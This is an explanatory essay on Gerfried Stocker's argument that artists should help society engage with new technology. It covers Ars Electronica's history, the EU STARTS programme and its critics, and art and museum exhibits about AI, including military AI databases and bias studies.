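# Gerfried Stocker on why artists must help society engage with AI

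## Stocker, Ars Electronica and the case for artists taking up new technology, 1986 to 2014

Gerfried Stocker (born 1964) is an Austrian media artist and telecommunications engineer. Since 1995 he has been artistic director of Ars Electronica, an organisation for art, technology and society in Linz, Austria. It began in 1979 as a festival focused on electronic music. Stocker argues that society should not leave a new technology to the engineers who build it and the companies that sell it, and that artists can open it to everyone else. The argument grew out of his work in media art, which is made with electronic and digital technology.

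Stocker, a carpenter's son, grew up in a Styrian village, according to Hirsch in *Creating the Future*, a 2019 history of Ars Electronica that Stocker co-edited. As a boy he heard about the Linz festival on the radio. He told Menezes (2017), in the *Studio International* interview *Gerfried Stocker*, that he first went in 1986, when he was about to leave university and doubted that he could live as this kind of artist. In Linz he met artists from around the world who were already doing so, and he has gone every year since. In 1987 he entered a piece for computer and analogue sound in the festival's new competition, but did not win a prize.

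Stocker was frustrated that he could spend months in a studio on a piece of electronic music and then find that hardly anyone wanted to sit in front of loudspeakers for half an hour to hear it. So he let the audience play. For the *Seilraum* ("rope room") of 1990, he and the software developer Horst Hörtner strung a kind of giant harp through 200 square metres of a gallery in Graz. Sensors reported each touch to a computer, which produced the sound. Hörtner and Stocker (1993) wrote in *Ein Ohr allein ist noch kein Wesen* that any contact, deliberate or accidental, made the visitor a "player". Stocker remembers gallery regulars behaving like children.

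In 1991 Stocker and Hörtner founded x-space, an artist-run laboratory in Graz, where Stocker worked on hardware and Hörtner on software. A work from 1994 is a good guide to what came later. A passer-by typed a message at a public terminal, and a robot on the rooftops spelled it out in naval semaphore. A camera in a neighbouring town filmed the robot, and a computer turned the signals back into letters. The route was indirect on purpose. Stocker and Hörtner wrote in *Winke Winke* that the effort of translating slowed digital communication down. People could watch a process that is normally too fast and too hidden to notice.

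Stocker's last large project as an independent artist was *Horizontal Radio* in June 1995, which he coordinated with the radio producer Heidi Grundmann. It linked 22 radio stations and 25 network nodes for 24 hours, and listeners could intervene in the broadcast. By then he was a candidate to run the Ars Electronica Center, a museum still under construction. The city of Linz had decided to move the Ars Electronica festival's budget to the new museum. In response, the festival's artistic director, Peter Weibel, resigned at a press briefing and declared Ars Electronica finished in its existing form. Hannes Leopoldseder, one of the founders, persuaded the city's decision-makers otherwise. Stocker, aged 30, became artistic director of both the museum and the festival.

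### The festival, the Prix, the Center and the Futurelab

The festival runs for five days each September, with exhibitions, concerts and talks on a yearly theme. News.at's *Rückkehr der Ars in die Linzer City bescherte Rekord an Besuchen* (2026) reports that it drew a record 125,000 visits in 2026. The top award of the Prix Ars Electronica, the competition that turned Stocker down in 1987, is the Golden Nica. The competition received 4,329 entries from 106 countries in 2026, according to Tips' *Zwischen Technologie, Gesellschaft und Verantwortung* (2026). Stocker and the jury also read the entries for trends, which feed into festival themes.

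The Ars Electronica Center opened in September 1996. It calls itself a museum but keeps no collection. Visitors handle the exhibits, and staff called Infotrainers help them and discuss the questions the exhibits raise. Its political aim, which Leopoldseder had set in a 1992 guideline, was to promote an informed society capable of making decisions. Ars Electronica's *Zukunft beginnt* (2026) repeats that guideline.

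The Futurelab, a research and development studio, started in the same year under Hörtner to build and renew the Center's exhibits. It soon also worked for paying clients. The Center's main attraction was the CAVE, a three-metre cube with 3D images projected on three walls and the floor. Until then, only universities and industrial developers had had access to such systems. Within its first year, the Futurelab was using the CAVE to simulate turbine flows for a subsidiary of the local steelworks.

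Stocker describes the parts of Ars Electronica as task forces. The Center deals with schools and the general public, the Futurelab with industry and research, and the festival and Prix with artists around the world.

### The argument

Stocker gave the fullest account of his reasoning in 2017, looking back on the late 1980s and early 1990s. Founders tend to remember their motives as clearer than they were, so earlier documents are a useful check. He told Tribe (1999), in *Burning Under the Fingernails*, that some media artists adopt new technologies out of a need to deal with the technologies' social impact, and that he had been one of them. In *TAKEOVER*, his essay for the 2001 festival, he wrote of the "territorial gains of art" in technology and its industries. His reasoning therefore dates from at least the late 1990s.

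The case for artists taking up new technology starts from a forecast that computers and networks would drive social and cultural change. Stocker says this was plain at the time, though only the occasional philosopher had written about it. Several of those philosophers sat on a panel at the 1988 Ars Electronica festival, where Vilém Flusser argued that electronic memories were reshaping cultural memory. The forecast was right, but by itself it doesn't give artists a role, since a technology can transform a society without their help.

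Stocker then turns to everyone else, saying that people talk about "that technology" and push it away as though it had nothing to do with them. If they leave it to scientists, politicians and industry, he says, they give up whatever power it contains and risk becoming exploited consumers. This argument skips a step. Most people leave bridges and vaccines to experts and benefit from doing so, because regulators and courts hold those experts to account. Stocker has to assume that nobody was holding the builders of digital networks to account in the same way. That assumption is easier to accept for the web of 1994, when Amazon was a new company, than for technology in general.

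Stocker looks to artists because he thinks no other group works as hard at communication. In his view, advertisers have the simpler task of selling something, while artists are devoted to getting a complicated idea across. He counts less on the finished artwork than on the artistic mind behind it. He admits this idea may sound esoteric, and Ars Electronica later developed it under the name "art thinking". He offers no evidence that artists work harder at communication than other groups, and working hard at it doesn't guarantee success. Plenty of good art is obscure, some of it deliberately.

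From this Stocker concludes that artists had a responsibility to enter the new territory and not leave it to industry or engineers, because "if artists can occupy it, this means that society can also occupy it".

Stocker wants the people who come in after the artists to move from user to creator, making or altering technology instead of only operating what somebody else designed. He also wants them to move from object to subject, so that they decide what to do with a technology instead of having others use it to measure them or sell to them. In 2009 he had described the same move as a leap from consumer to designer and producer. He settles on "competent" as the word for what they should become. He does not expect five days in Linz to make anyone an expert, but he wants people to go home feeling that they could do this too.

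### From artists to society

The step from artists to society is the weakest part of the argument. On one reading it is trivially true, because artists are members of society and so society is already present wherever they are, but then people who are not artists gain nothing.

It could also show by example that if some people outside industry can master a technology, others can too. But Stocker had a qualification in telecommunications engineering, and Hörtner had studied telematics and civil engineering. Engineers who made art could evidently occupy the new media, but part of x-space's business was technical work for other artists who lacked the skills, which suggests that the barrier remained for many artists.

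Stocker's argument depends on a causal claim, that artists' work helps other people engage with new technology. For that to be true, the work has to reach a good part of the public, visitors have to learn something that applies to technology outside the gallery, and they need some way to act on it after they go home.

When Sollfrank (2001), in *Die digitale Revolution und ihre Künstler-Kinder*, pressed Stocker on the claim that artists' methods were spreading into the rest of society, he called it more "wishful thinking" than "hard fact". He insisted that the developments were real but came in homeopathic doses, and said art would probably always be a niche. He did not think the small scale counted against it. In his essay for the same festival, he compared art to minerals dissolving in a fluid, invisible to people who look with the usual criteria but still at work. This appealing image makes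 the claim nearly impossible to check, because an influence that leaves no trace can't be distinguished from no influence.

What visitors learn depends on the work. Someone who blundered through the *Seilraum* discovered that a room could sense them and respond. They did not learn how the sensors worked, and they were players rather than creators, because Hörtner and Stocker had decided what a touch could do. The pair's sound poles for the 1992 Expo in Seville went further by letting visitors play with the rules that governed the poles' reactions. Ken Goldberg's *Telegarden*, at the Center from 1996, let people all over the world tend a real flowerbed through a web page and a robot arm. Newcomers had to log in 100 times before planting a seed. The work came closer to teaching users how an online community shares a resource, which they could apply elsewhere.

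The early web supported Stocker's argument about means of acting, because anyone with a connection could publish on it. The Center supplied the connection. Hirsch reports that many young people bought annual passes to go online there after school, and that some skipped school to do it. This is the best early evidence of the public following artists into a new medium, though a fast line and a row of terminals did more to make that possible than any artwork. In 2004 Ars Electronica also opened a Prix category for digital communities, which rewarded people for building networks others could use. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling had been gloomier at the festival in 1990, when he said that a capitalist society optimises its media for profit and contains or subverts attempts at revolutionary breakthrough. If he was right, artists and their public may keep hold of a medium only until somebody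 works out how to make money from it.

*The History of the Interface in Interactive Art*, an essay on the genre, concedes that interactive art lacks distance from the technology it comments on, because the artist has to judge that technology while using it. Financial dependence on technology companies makes this worse. The CAVE came from a laboratory at the University of Illinois at Chicago, but it ran on expensive graphics computers made by the American company Silicon Graphics, which the Center could afford because the company took 80% off the price. Artists were therefore using this technology partly at its manufacturer's invitation. Even so, some of them made work that was critical of the technology and that a steelworks would have had no reason to commission. In *World Skin* (1997), which Maurice Benayoun and Jean-Baptiste Barrière made with the Futurelab, visitors carried a camera through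 a landscape of war photographs. Whatever they photographed vanished, leaving a white patch, and they received a print of what they had erased.

Sollfrank raised a different worry, that society might copy the wrong things from artists. She argued that the inventive artist with no fixed job was becoming a model for an economy that was dismantling secure employment, and that stories about nomadic hackers helped make it acceptable. Stocker doubted that the wider population could learn anything from such a model. He said that being wildly creative and never knowing how to pay the next rent was no example to anyone, and that a young hacker's enthusiasm for changing firms every few weeks did not make neoliberal economics fit for society. This was a fair answer about what he wanted, but it did not address what employers would take from the example.

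### Objections from art, engineering and education

People in the fields that Stocker hoped to connect were at first unimpressed. He recalls that until the 2000s the founders' formula of art, technology and society was "more like a curse". Art purists found the interactive work too playful and merely technical, and said that Ars Electronica involved too much technology and society to be truly art. Engineers told him that Ars Electronica was not a university and so had nothing to do with research and development. People in education and social studies saw crazy projects that nobody understood and that had no function in schools or society.

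He tells all of them that experts aim for the top of their own discipline, see little need to look beyond it, and so miss what lies between the disciplines. Ars Electronica, he says, develops the three areas together and looks for the "hotspots" where they touch, because that is where the value is. He has argued this from the start, calling the three "an integrated field of endeavor" in *Vector in Open Space*, his 1996 text on the new Center. He says the critics eventually came round, but the interview includes no one else's account of this.

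The reply works best against criticism from engineers. The Futurelab found industrial clients almost at once, and in 2012 it flew 50 illuminated drones in formation over the Danube. But this success weakens the larger argument, because a studio partly funded by commissions is not obviously keeping technology out of industry's hands. Stocker also advises numerous companies on creativity and innovation, according to Salzburger Festspiele's *Gerfried Stocker* (2024).

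He also tells the purists that exploring new technology was always "extremely political", whatever it looked like. Here he defends the work's seriousness but not its quality as art, which was half of their complaint. The quarrel also predated his directorship. Before 1995, critics had accused Weibel's team of too much theory and avant-garde, and had accused the broadcasters who ran the Prix of preferring spectacle to substance.

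The educators' objection is the most serious for Stocker's case, because he relies so heavily on artists' gift for communication. He doesn't acknowledge this in the interview, but the Center's own practice partly supports the objection. He planned for the Infotrainers from the beginning because many of the installations were too unfamiliar for visitors to work out alone.

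## Art thinking and the European Union's STARTS programme, from 2015

By the mid-2010s Stocker was making his case to people who controlled budgets. Ars Electronica devoted its 2014 festival, "C – what it takes to change", to the part art can play in innovation. According to the festival's pamphlet, politicians and businesses all wanted creativity but did little to cultivate it. Stocker built his essay *Artists as catalysts for Innovation* around that pamphlet. He mentions that Ars Electronica has worked between art, technology and society for 37 years, which dates the essay to about 2016.

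Stocker argues that today's problems are too large for any one group of experts, and that experts who agree in principle to cooperate still need something to get them started. He compares artists to a chemical catalyst, which lowers the energy a reaction needs to start and comes out unchanged. The substances in this comparison are disciplines with different working habits and sometimes different worldviews. He thinks people now live so closely with technology that the standards of engineering and design are no longer enough to judge whether an innovation is a good one, though he doesn't think engineers are running out of solutions.

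Stocker's comparison of artists to catalysts is a good one, but it conflicts with his argument in one respect. A catalyst speeds up a reaction that was already possible, without changing its final balance. Artists who worked like that would help companies arrive sooner at wherever they were already going. Stocker wants more than that, since the pamphlet raises the possibility of taking a different direction altogether. He also admits that these projects need skilful moderation, which leaves it unclear whether the artist or the moderator is the catalyst.

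### Art thinking

Stocker calls art thinking a further development of design thinking, a popular business method in which a team studies users, defines their problem and tests prototypes until one solves it. (The earlier 2014 pamphlet had listed design thinking among the clever techniques that cannot produce innovation by planning.) Art thinking is supposed to come earlier, before anyone has decided which problem to work on. A group of artists, technologists, social activists and entrepreneurs starts from an artistic project and imagines several possible futures. It then works backwards to the questions people would have to answer to get there. Stocker gives the example of the self-driving car and asks what the questions were if it is the answer. A group might ask who pays when one crashes, or whether the city wanted more cars at all.

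The chemistry in the essay is Stocker's, but he presents this procedure, which he calls Creative Questions, as joint work. Ars Electronica was testing and refining art thinking with Hakuhodo, Japan's second-largest advertising agency, although Stocker thinks advertisers have an easier job than artists.

Scenario planners and philosophers of technology also ask questions like these, and Stocker gives no evidence that starting from an artwork produces better ones. The most likely practical advantage is that an artwork gives a mixed group something strange to argue about that belongs to none of their professions. But a company that pays for questions can also choose which of them to pursue, which is probably the method's main weakness. Stocker's long list of corporate partners shows that companies will buy the method, but not what they do with the questions afterwards.

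### How STARTS works

The European Commission funded a similar idea. Its digital policy department, DG CONNECT, launched STARTS in 2015, and the first funded projects began in December 2016. Most of what follows about the programme comes from S+T+ARTS's ten-year review, *Science + Technology + Arts*, published in 2026. Ars Electronica produced the review with a STARTS grant, and Stocker is one of the book's four editors. It is therefore a good source on what the organisers did and believed, but a weaker one on whether the programme worked.

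Christophe De Jaeger of Gluon, a partner organisation in Brussels, traces the programme to a visit by the Commission official Ralph Dum to a university in the city, where artists were working with computing researchers. He writes that policymakers expected from the outset that cooperation between artists, researchers and industry would help Europe's digital innovation and competitiveness.

The EU put more than €65 million into STARTS between 2016 and 2025, a small sum compared with the budget of over €90 billion for Horizon Europe, its current research programme. More than €19 million of the STARTS money funded 381 residencies, at about €50,000 each. In a residency, an artist works with a laboratory, company or public body on an agreed problem, usually with mentors. For instance, the artist David Rickard and the Polish envelope maker Plast-Farb developed an envelope that the recipient can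 turn inside out and reuse. The company won a national award for innovative products, and Rickard used the envelopes in a conceptual work about European borders, which also tested whether post offices would accept them.

The Commission also appointed 32 institutions in 21 regions as regional centres to connect this kind of work to local problems and industry. Other projects ran training, including MUSAE, which taught art thinking to small and medium-sized companies.

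The best-known part of the programme is the STARTS Prize, which Ars Electronica has organised since 2016. Each year a jury awards two grand prizes of €20,000. The prize for innovative collaboration rewards work that artists do with industry or technology and that opens new routes to innovation. The prize for artistic exploration goes to art that could change how people use or see a technology. In 2024, the collaboration prize went to Arts at CERN, the artists' programme of the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the exploration prize went to *Calculating Empires*, in which Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler chart five centuries of technology and power (Ars Electronica, 2024). Ars Electronica was also a partner in 10 of the 26 STARTS projects that the review lists.

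### The AI War Cloud Database

Sarah Ciston, an American artist and researcher, won the exploration prize in 2025 for a database of military AI that anyone can browse. According to XRMust's *S+T+ARTS 2025 Winners* (2025), the jury chose from 1,657 entries from 90 countries.

Ars Electronica's *AI War Cloud Database* describes how Ciston collected more than 50 examples, spanning 25 years, of systems that automate or inform decisions in war. They include MetaConstellation, which the American company Palantir supplies to Ukraine, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to mark people as possible targets. Ciston sorted the systems by task and set them beside commercial products that do the same type of task. Tables and network graphs let users trace which companies and countries work together. The material is all public: journalism, academic papers, patents, government tenders, company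 websites and, where Ciston could get it, source code. The project is open source and still growing, and Ciston describes it as a small sample of the field.

A viewer can learn most from the comparison of tasks. A streaming service ranks films by how well they fit a pattern in someone's viewing, and a targeting system can rank people in the same way using surveillance data. The comparison can help viewers see why both systems make mistakes, since fitting a pattern proves nothing about a particular film or person, and why an error rate that is tolerable when recommending films is monstrous when targeting people. Stocker's argument depends on artworks teaching things that people can use outside the gallery, as this one does.

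Some of the other connections are weaker. re:publica's *AI War Cloud*, a conference listing for the project, stresses that military tools rely on the "very same types" of data and models as consumer products. But hospitals and artillery units both use statistics, and that doesn't involve hospitals in artillery fire. The link is more serious when one company makes both the military and consumer products, because customers' money or data may then support the military work. The database contains both kinds of link, and viewers have to distinguish them.

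One of the best-known examples also gets the order of events backwards. In the Ars Electronica interview *Tracing the Invisible Lines Between Devices and Drones*, Ciston says that the makers of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps people's homes, now design bomb sweepers. But iRobot was building military robots before it launched the Roomba in 2002, and it sold its military business in 2016. Ciston does say that technology moves in both directions between war and the home, so the general point holds, but the order matters because the work's whole value lies in tracing connections.

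Asked what people can do, Ciston suggests that they learn the basics of how AI works, distrust the hype, opt out where possible and choose companies whose values they share. These steps have little influence on a defence ministry. Programmers and policymakers have more, and the work has reached at least some programmers, since CCC's *AI War Cloud Database* lists it as an installation at an event of the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association. Those visitors were probably already better informed than most people. The prize jury called the project promising but still at an early stage, and urged "broader public engagement".

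### The charge of instrumentalisation

In *ART and DG CONNECT*, Paul T. Kidd (2016) attacked STARTS while its first €8 million call for proposals was still open. His blog presents him as having long experience designing computing products. He wrote the posts partly as conversations with "Julia", an artist who seems to be a literary device. He defined instrumentalising people as using them as a means to an end, and he accused the Commission of using artists to supply creativity to technologists and to refresh its own image. He compared them to the artists whom 18th- and 19th-century scientists took along to sketch plants, and called them "handmaidens".

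Kidd approved of artists choosing to make their own work more practical, which he called self-instrumentalisation, provided that they also controlled the money. This sets him apart from people who reject any function for art, one of the two camps that Lerchenfeld (2025), the magazine of Hamburg's art school, describes in a long-running German debate. Stocker could never satisfy that camp, because he wants art to have a function. Kidd's question about who decides is harder for Stocker to dismiss, since it applies Stocker's own distinction between subject and object to the artists themselves.

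But Kidd argues that the objection would rule out too much. Anyone who hires a plumber uses a person as a means. Kant's rule forbids treating people *merely* as means, and artists who apply for a paid residency have agreed to the arrangement and usually have aims of their own.

A better version would focus on selection. A funder that chooses the topics, partners and juries doesn't need to censor anyone. Artists notice which proposals win, and those with awkward ideas tone them down or apply elsewhere. The art will drift towards what the funder wanted even if every artist in the programme is happy.

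The S+T+ARTS review offers some support for this version. The prize's criteria include alignment with European priorities such as the Green Deal, the EU's climate policy. Veronika Liebl of Ars Electronica argues that without cultural engagement the campaign to "Buy European" technology will remain a slogan. With STARTS, she writes, Europe's digital future can be "believed in by Europeans". Her argument treats art as a means to public acceptance, whereas Gerfried Stocker, Ars Electronica's artistic director, wants artists to open technology to dispute.

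The drift can also happen after a residency ends. For a project called *Vegetable Vendetta*, the artist Jeroen van der Most built an AI "Robin Hood" that took the branding tricks of luxury labels and unhealthy-food multinationals and gave them to small sustainable growers. It was good satire of marketing, but some months later it led to a business service, a set of guides to using generative AI in small companies' communications. The growers may well have been glad of the help.

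The organisers have replies. Ana Maria Carabelea of Ars Electronica says that hosts try to avoid instrumentalisation by designing residencies to benefit the artists, with mentors, workshops and new skills. She adds that artists enter as active participants and not as guests. This answers a complaint about exploitation better than Kidd's complaint about control, since even well-treated employees don't set company policy. Zeynep Birsel and two colleagues at Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam laboratory for technology and society, go further. They want people to ask how contact with art could make science and technology more responsible, instead of asking art to "add value" to science. Stocker rightly insists that artists and their partners have equal status, but he doesn't say how an artist on a short contract can enforce this against a corporation.

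The list of winners and the choice of jury are the best reply to the charge that the Commission only wanted artists as handmaidens. Asked in the interview whether using AI in war can be justified, Ciston answered "No." The jury praised the work and pointed to rearmament "across Europe and globally", so the criticism included the EU. In 2026 the exploration prize went to Hito Steyerl's film installation *Mechanical Kurds*, about Syrian Kurdish refugees in an Iraqi camp who labelled images for training computer vision, which is also used in military drones. That year's jury included Ralph Dum, who had helped to launch STARTS. The jurors wrote in their statement that the early promises of technology had decayed into "new forms of global exploitation" (S+T+ARTS, 2026).

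A prize mostly honours work that others have paid for. Ciston was a fellow at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, a German research institute, at the time of the award (CAIS, 2025). Prize money over the decade totalled €480,000, less than 1% of what the EU spent on STARTS and a fraction of what the residencies received.

So one programme can serve both innovation and criticism, at least when it keeps them separate. A jury can reward an attack on the technology industry because no company is waiting for a prototype. In a residency the company is a partner, so it would be harder to accommodate an artist who concluded that the partner's product should not exist. Carabelea praises residencies that raise ethical questions before development begins, which is valuable but assumes that development will follow.

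### What STARTS measured, and the end of its funding

Kidd also predicted that once the Commission had committed its €8 million, it would have no choice but to proclaim a massive success. Ten years later Liebl writes that the question "is no longer whether STARTS has proven its value". Since a programme could receive such praise whether it had succeeded or failed, STARTS has to be judged on evidence of what it achieved.

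Much of that evidence consists of counts of residencies, partner organisations (more than 165 in 26 countries) and prize entries (nearly 19,000 by 2025). The contributors to the review say that the real value lies in relationships, new ways of thinking and slow social change. Simona De Rosa and Stella Diakou of T6 Ecosystems, an Italian research company, concede that projects may seem to underperform on conventional measures. They use their own method to look for social, economic, technological, political and environmental effects, and have so far drawn on 41 interviews and 32 questionnaires from seven editions of the prize and some residencies. Social impact was rated the most important kind of impact for 35% of projects from the 2021 to 2023 prizes.

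HacTe, a Barcelona centre for art, science and technology, studied one set of residencies more closely, through 22 artists' diaries, 22 reports by facilitators, 27 interviews and a focus group. Participants can explain how a collaboration went and where it got stuck, but it would take surveys of visitors to establish whether the public came to understand a technology better. Establishing whether the company would have done as well with a good industrial designer would take comparisons with similar teams that had no artist.

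The most convincing findings are modest ones about how to run a project. Better Factory, the manufacturing scheme that paired Rickard with Plast-Farb, ran 16 collaborations in two rounds. In the first, teams that chose not to meet in person early on had many misunderstandings. The organisers made early meetings compulsory in the second round, and the problem went away. Birsel and her colleagues found that projects often falter when they lack "translators", people who can explain each side to the other. In the residencies that HacTe studied, people other than the artists worked as facilitators, with the job title Innovation Catalyst. This is awkward for Stocker's essay because, although the artists may have supplied the ideas, getting the disciplines to interact was a separate job.

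Lija Groenewoud van Vliet of In4Art, a Dutch partner, asks for patience. Projects typically leave a residency with something between a laboratory-tested prototype and one demonstrated in real conditions, and she thinks the "treasure" might turn up only ten years later. That is fair, and much ordinary research is just as slow. The earliest residencies are now nearly ten years old, so the organisers can check her prediction against them.

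STARTS may not have the money to continue. De Jaeger calls its future "precarious" and says that support for continuing it is shrinking, but gives only vague reasons. Every grant in the review's list ends by 31 December 2026. The 2026 prize was the last under the programme, according to Ars Electronica's *Negotiating Humanity* (2026), and it drew a record 2,719 entries, 64% more than the year before. Liebl wants the EU to fund STARTS permanently, as it funds scientific infrastructure. Others hope to move its methods into the New European Bauhaus, an EU initiative on design and sustainability. Krisztina Stump, the Commission official who wrote the review's foreword, says that the experience of STARTS will continue to inspire European innovation policy, but does not promise more money.

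## The argument applied to artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2021

Ars Electronica devoted its 2017 festival, "AI: The Other I", to artificial intelligence, and mostly to machine learning, in which developers train software on examples instead of writing its rules. Stocker's essay opens the festival catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which he edited with Christine Schöpf and Hannes Leopoldseder. Before the festival, Estorick (2017) interviewed him for the art magazine *Flash Art* in *Frontier Fears*. Much of what he said in the two texts is about AI rather than art, and whether it is true doesn't depend on artists working with AI.

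### Near and distant dangers

Stocker told Estorick that machine learning had changed the technology a great deal, but people's fears and fantasies had hardly changed, except that more of them now worried about surveillance. He was surprised that twenty years of discoveries about the brain had made so little difference to how people talked about artificial ones. In the catalogue he called AI a projection surface for yearnings and fears. He was probably right that the fears had changed little, since stories of machines turning on their makers are older than computers, but old fears can still be justified.

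Stocker wanted people to pay more attention to nearer dangers. In the catalogue he suggested resisting the thrill of "Terminator scenarios a century hence". He was more careful in the interview, saying that people should consider the risk of machines outliving humans in a hundred years, but should also work out how to avoid harm from powerful control systems that run by themselves. He said people had already lost much of their privacy and now had to ask how to avoid losing their individual autonomy.

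Stocker used traffic lights as an example. A city can connect its lights to a system that controls traffic everywhere at once and therefore also monitors it. Stocker thought the danger was that the lights look the same as before. A driver waiting at red can't tell whether the light is run by a simple timer or by a system that gives other people's journeys priority.

Stocker gave no reason for the figure of a hundred years, and AI has since advanced much too fast for anyone to rely on it. His main point does not depend on the figure. A city that cannot inspect or override its own traffic system has a problem today. People who worry about far more capable machines fear something similar, that humans will hand over decisions and be unable to take them back. The two concerns compete for attention and money, but better ways to inspect and override automated systems would help with both.

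The Serbian artist and researcher Vladan Joler was harsher about the distant risk. He contributed to *The Practice of Art and AI*, a later book by Stocker, Markus Jandl and Andreas J. Hirsch. Joler called talk of a "singularity", a point at which machines overtake human intelligence, a veil for exploitation that is already happening. He was more worried that people could no longer live, communicate or move around a city without technology from a few monopolies. That is a serious worry, but a danger can be real even if companies profit from talk of it.

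Stocker returned to autonomy in his essay for *Out of the Box* (2019), another festival catalogue he edited with Schöpf and Leopoldseder. He wrote that people had so far mostly used computers to do things they used to do without them. Now they were beginning to digitise thinking and decision-making, and so to move "from automation to autonomy". In 2017 he had treated autonomy as something people might lose, presumably by giving it to machines as he described in 2019. He still thought general AI, which could handle any task a person can, was far in the future.

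But Ars Electronica's *Compass* (2019), a press release, also quoted him as saying that however intelligent machines become, "we will always be the ones who determine" whether they cause our problems or help to solve them. The line works well enough as encouragement. As a forecast, it conflicts with his own warning about losing autonomy, which could not happen if people will always be in charge.

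Stocker also worried that trained systems were copying society's cultural and gender biases, which he told Estorick was technically unsurprising. If a company has mostly hired men and trains a program on its past decisions, the program will tend to pick men. Such systems would soon make a great many decisions, so he concluded that society must not leave them "up to engineers and private companies".

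This case is stronger than the one he had made for digital technology in general, which depended on the assumption that nobody was holding the technology's builders to account. For AI, he could point to a known defect and to the shift he described in the catalogue, in which research moved from the military and elite universities to the big internet companies, although the military had not been a model of public accountability either. The case still only supports outside scrutiny, which regulators, journalists or auditors could provide, so Stocker needed a further argument for artists.

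### The case for artists

Stocker came closest to explaining why society needs artists when he said that people must find ways to make the new systems and their effects legible, even when the systems benefit everyone, but in the interview he gave this task to architects and designers. He said that a number of artists were looking at bias, and that machine learning attracted artists because it took them back to the origins of creativity, much as photography had in the 1840s. That attraction might explain artists' interest in AI, but it doesn't show that society needs their help with it.

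The 2017 exhibition supported Stocker's argument better than he did. Sam Lavigne, Brian Clifton and Francis Tseng showed *White Collar Crime Risk Zones*, which forecasts financial crime with the methods of predictive policing, software that police use to predict where crime will happen. The high-risk areas on its map cluster around business districts. The work is funny, and it shows within seconds that the real software's forecasts depend on which crimes somebody chose to count.

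Stocker gave artists a larger role in the 2019 catalogue, where he presented art as a critical thinker's "second opinion" on the digital revolution. He said artists bring to it, among other things, a habit of "making the invisible visible", dissatisfaction with simple answers and scepticism towards default solutions. The medical comparison is appealing but inexact, because a doctor giving a second opinion has looked at the same scans as the first, while artists rarely see a company's training data or code. Many could not use them anyway, because serious artistic work with deep learning takes considerable technical knowledge and programming skill, according to Hirsch in *The Practice of Art and AI*. He also suspects that the easier tools make everyone's results look alike.

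Stocker also said that Ars Electronica's history proves that collaboration between art, technology and society is effective, because the scenarios in its artworks, good and bad, are increasingly coming true. This would show that artists are good at prediction only if somebody had also counted the scenarios that never happened. It is weaker evidence that the collaboration is effective, because the warnings did not prevent the bad scenarios that came true.

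By 2021, Stocker, Jandl and Hirsch were arguing that engineers and policymakers could not shape a humane use of AI alone, and that artists needed sustained public funding to help. Ars Electronica had just coordinated such a publicly funded programme, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The book also includes a doubt raised by Jurij Krpan, who runs the Kapelica Gallery in Ljubljana. He said that artists had noticed the biases in algorithms very quickly, and then asked, "are the engineers really listening to us?"

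### Understanding AI

Stocker could try out the method in his own museum. The Ars Electronica Center reopened on 27 May 2019 after a €4 million redesign, with €2.5 million from the city of Linz. Stocker wanted to make visitors "AI-savvy". The main AI exhibition was "Understanding AI". In Ars Electronica's interview *Understanding AI*, the researcher Ali Nikrang said a team had been planning it in almost weekly meetings since May 2018. The Futurelab made some installations to explain neural networks and others to raise awkward questions about their use.

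The driving exhibit stood in the Machine Learning Studio, where staff called tech trainers helped visitors. It used Donkey Cars, small remote-controlled cars with a camera and a cheap single-board computer. A visitor first steered the car round a course while the system recorded the camera images, steering and speed. A neural network was then trained on these recordings until, given a camera image, it could roughly reproduce the visitor's steering in similar places. The network then drove the car itself. The University of Tartu, which uses the same cars for teaching, has a demonstration with a network trained on 20 clean laps.

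The car learns from recordings of a person driving, without being given a rule such as "keep between the lines". It picks up the driver's bad habits too, so if the driver cuts corners, the car probably will as well. It also has trouble with situations missing from the recordings. If the driver never strayed off course, the car has no example of how to get back. A visitor who understands this also understands the main way hiring software becomes biased, and has learned it by causing the fault. In Stocker's terms, visitors also came closer to being creators here than in the *Seilraum*.

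However, the exhibit is weak evidence that artists are needed to help society engage with AI. Ars Electronica's *Donkey Car* (2020) acknowledges that the Donkey Car is an open-source project by volunteers who like building self-driving cars. Hobbyists and museum staff deserve most of the credit.

At another station, visitors decided whether a mouse should be afraid of an elephant, a trout or a cat. Their answers trained a network that was given only a few features of each animal, such as its weight, speed, claws and teeth. Another exhibit spread an object-recognition network over eleven large screens, so that people could follow its processing of an image from simple lines and curves to complex patterns. Both exhibits showed the steps of a process that is normally hidden, which is close to what Stocker meant by legibility.

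A station on online abuse was more troubling. Visitors moderated anonymised comments from Austrian internet forums, and a system learned from their decisions which comments to remove. According to the press release, Austrian media could use the system after enough training. Visitors got a small say in the rules of public debate, but they also did unpaid labelling work for publishers. The system would also learn the standards of people who visit technology museums, who may not be typical of Austrians. The station would have worked very well as an exhibit about these problems.

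In the foyer, visitors used GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI had announced that February. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text to continue any English passage it was given. In the installation *GPT-2: Sprachfelder* ("language fields"), people typed something in, read the few sentences it returned and looked for the limits of the model's comprehension. Ars Electronica said in 2026 that it had developed the installation with OpenAI, but the original credits name OpenAI for GPT-2, alongside the Futurelab, so OpenAI may have contributed little more than the model.

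This let people in Linz try a language model three years before ChatGPT, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. It was an excellent example of a museum opening up a technology early. But the accompanying text read "Humans are still in the lead", and a lesson based on a system's current failings goes out of date when the system does. The planners knew the general danger, since Nikrang said they rejected some ideas because what was brand new in 2018 might soon be old. The exhibition was still open in June 2026, according to Donauregion's *Understanding AI*, a tourist listing. The driving exhibit has aged better because it shows how a system learns rather than what it does badly.

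The exhibition also mixed criticism with company demonstrations. Ars Electronica's *Understanding AI* lists 35 exhibits, including a landscape generator from the chipmaker Nvidia, a face-editing program from OpenAI and the AI newsreader of China's state news agency. The critical works included *Anatomy of an AI*, in which Joler and Kate Crawford traced the labour and raw materials behind an Amazon smart speaker, and *Project Alias*, a device that sits on a smart speaker and gives the owner more control over it. The demonstrations let people try the products, but the makers had little reason to include examples of the products failing.

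### Gender Shades

One exhibit, *Gender Shades*, had already changed the industry. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published it in February 2018. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate of any program was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

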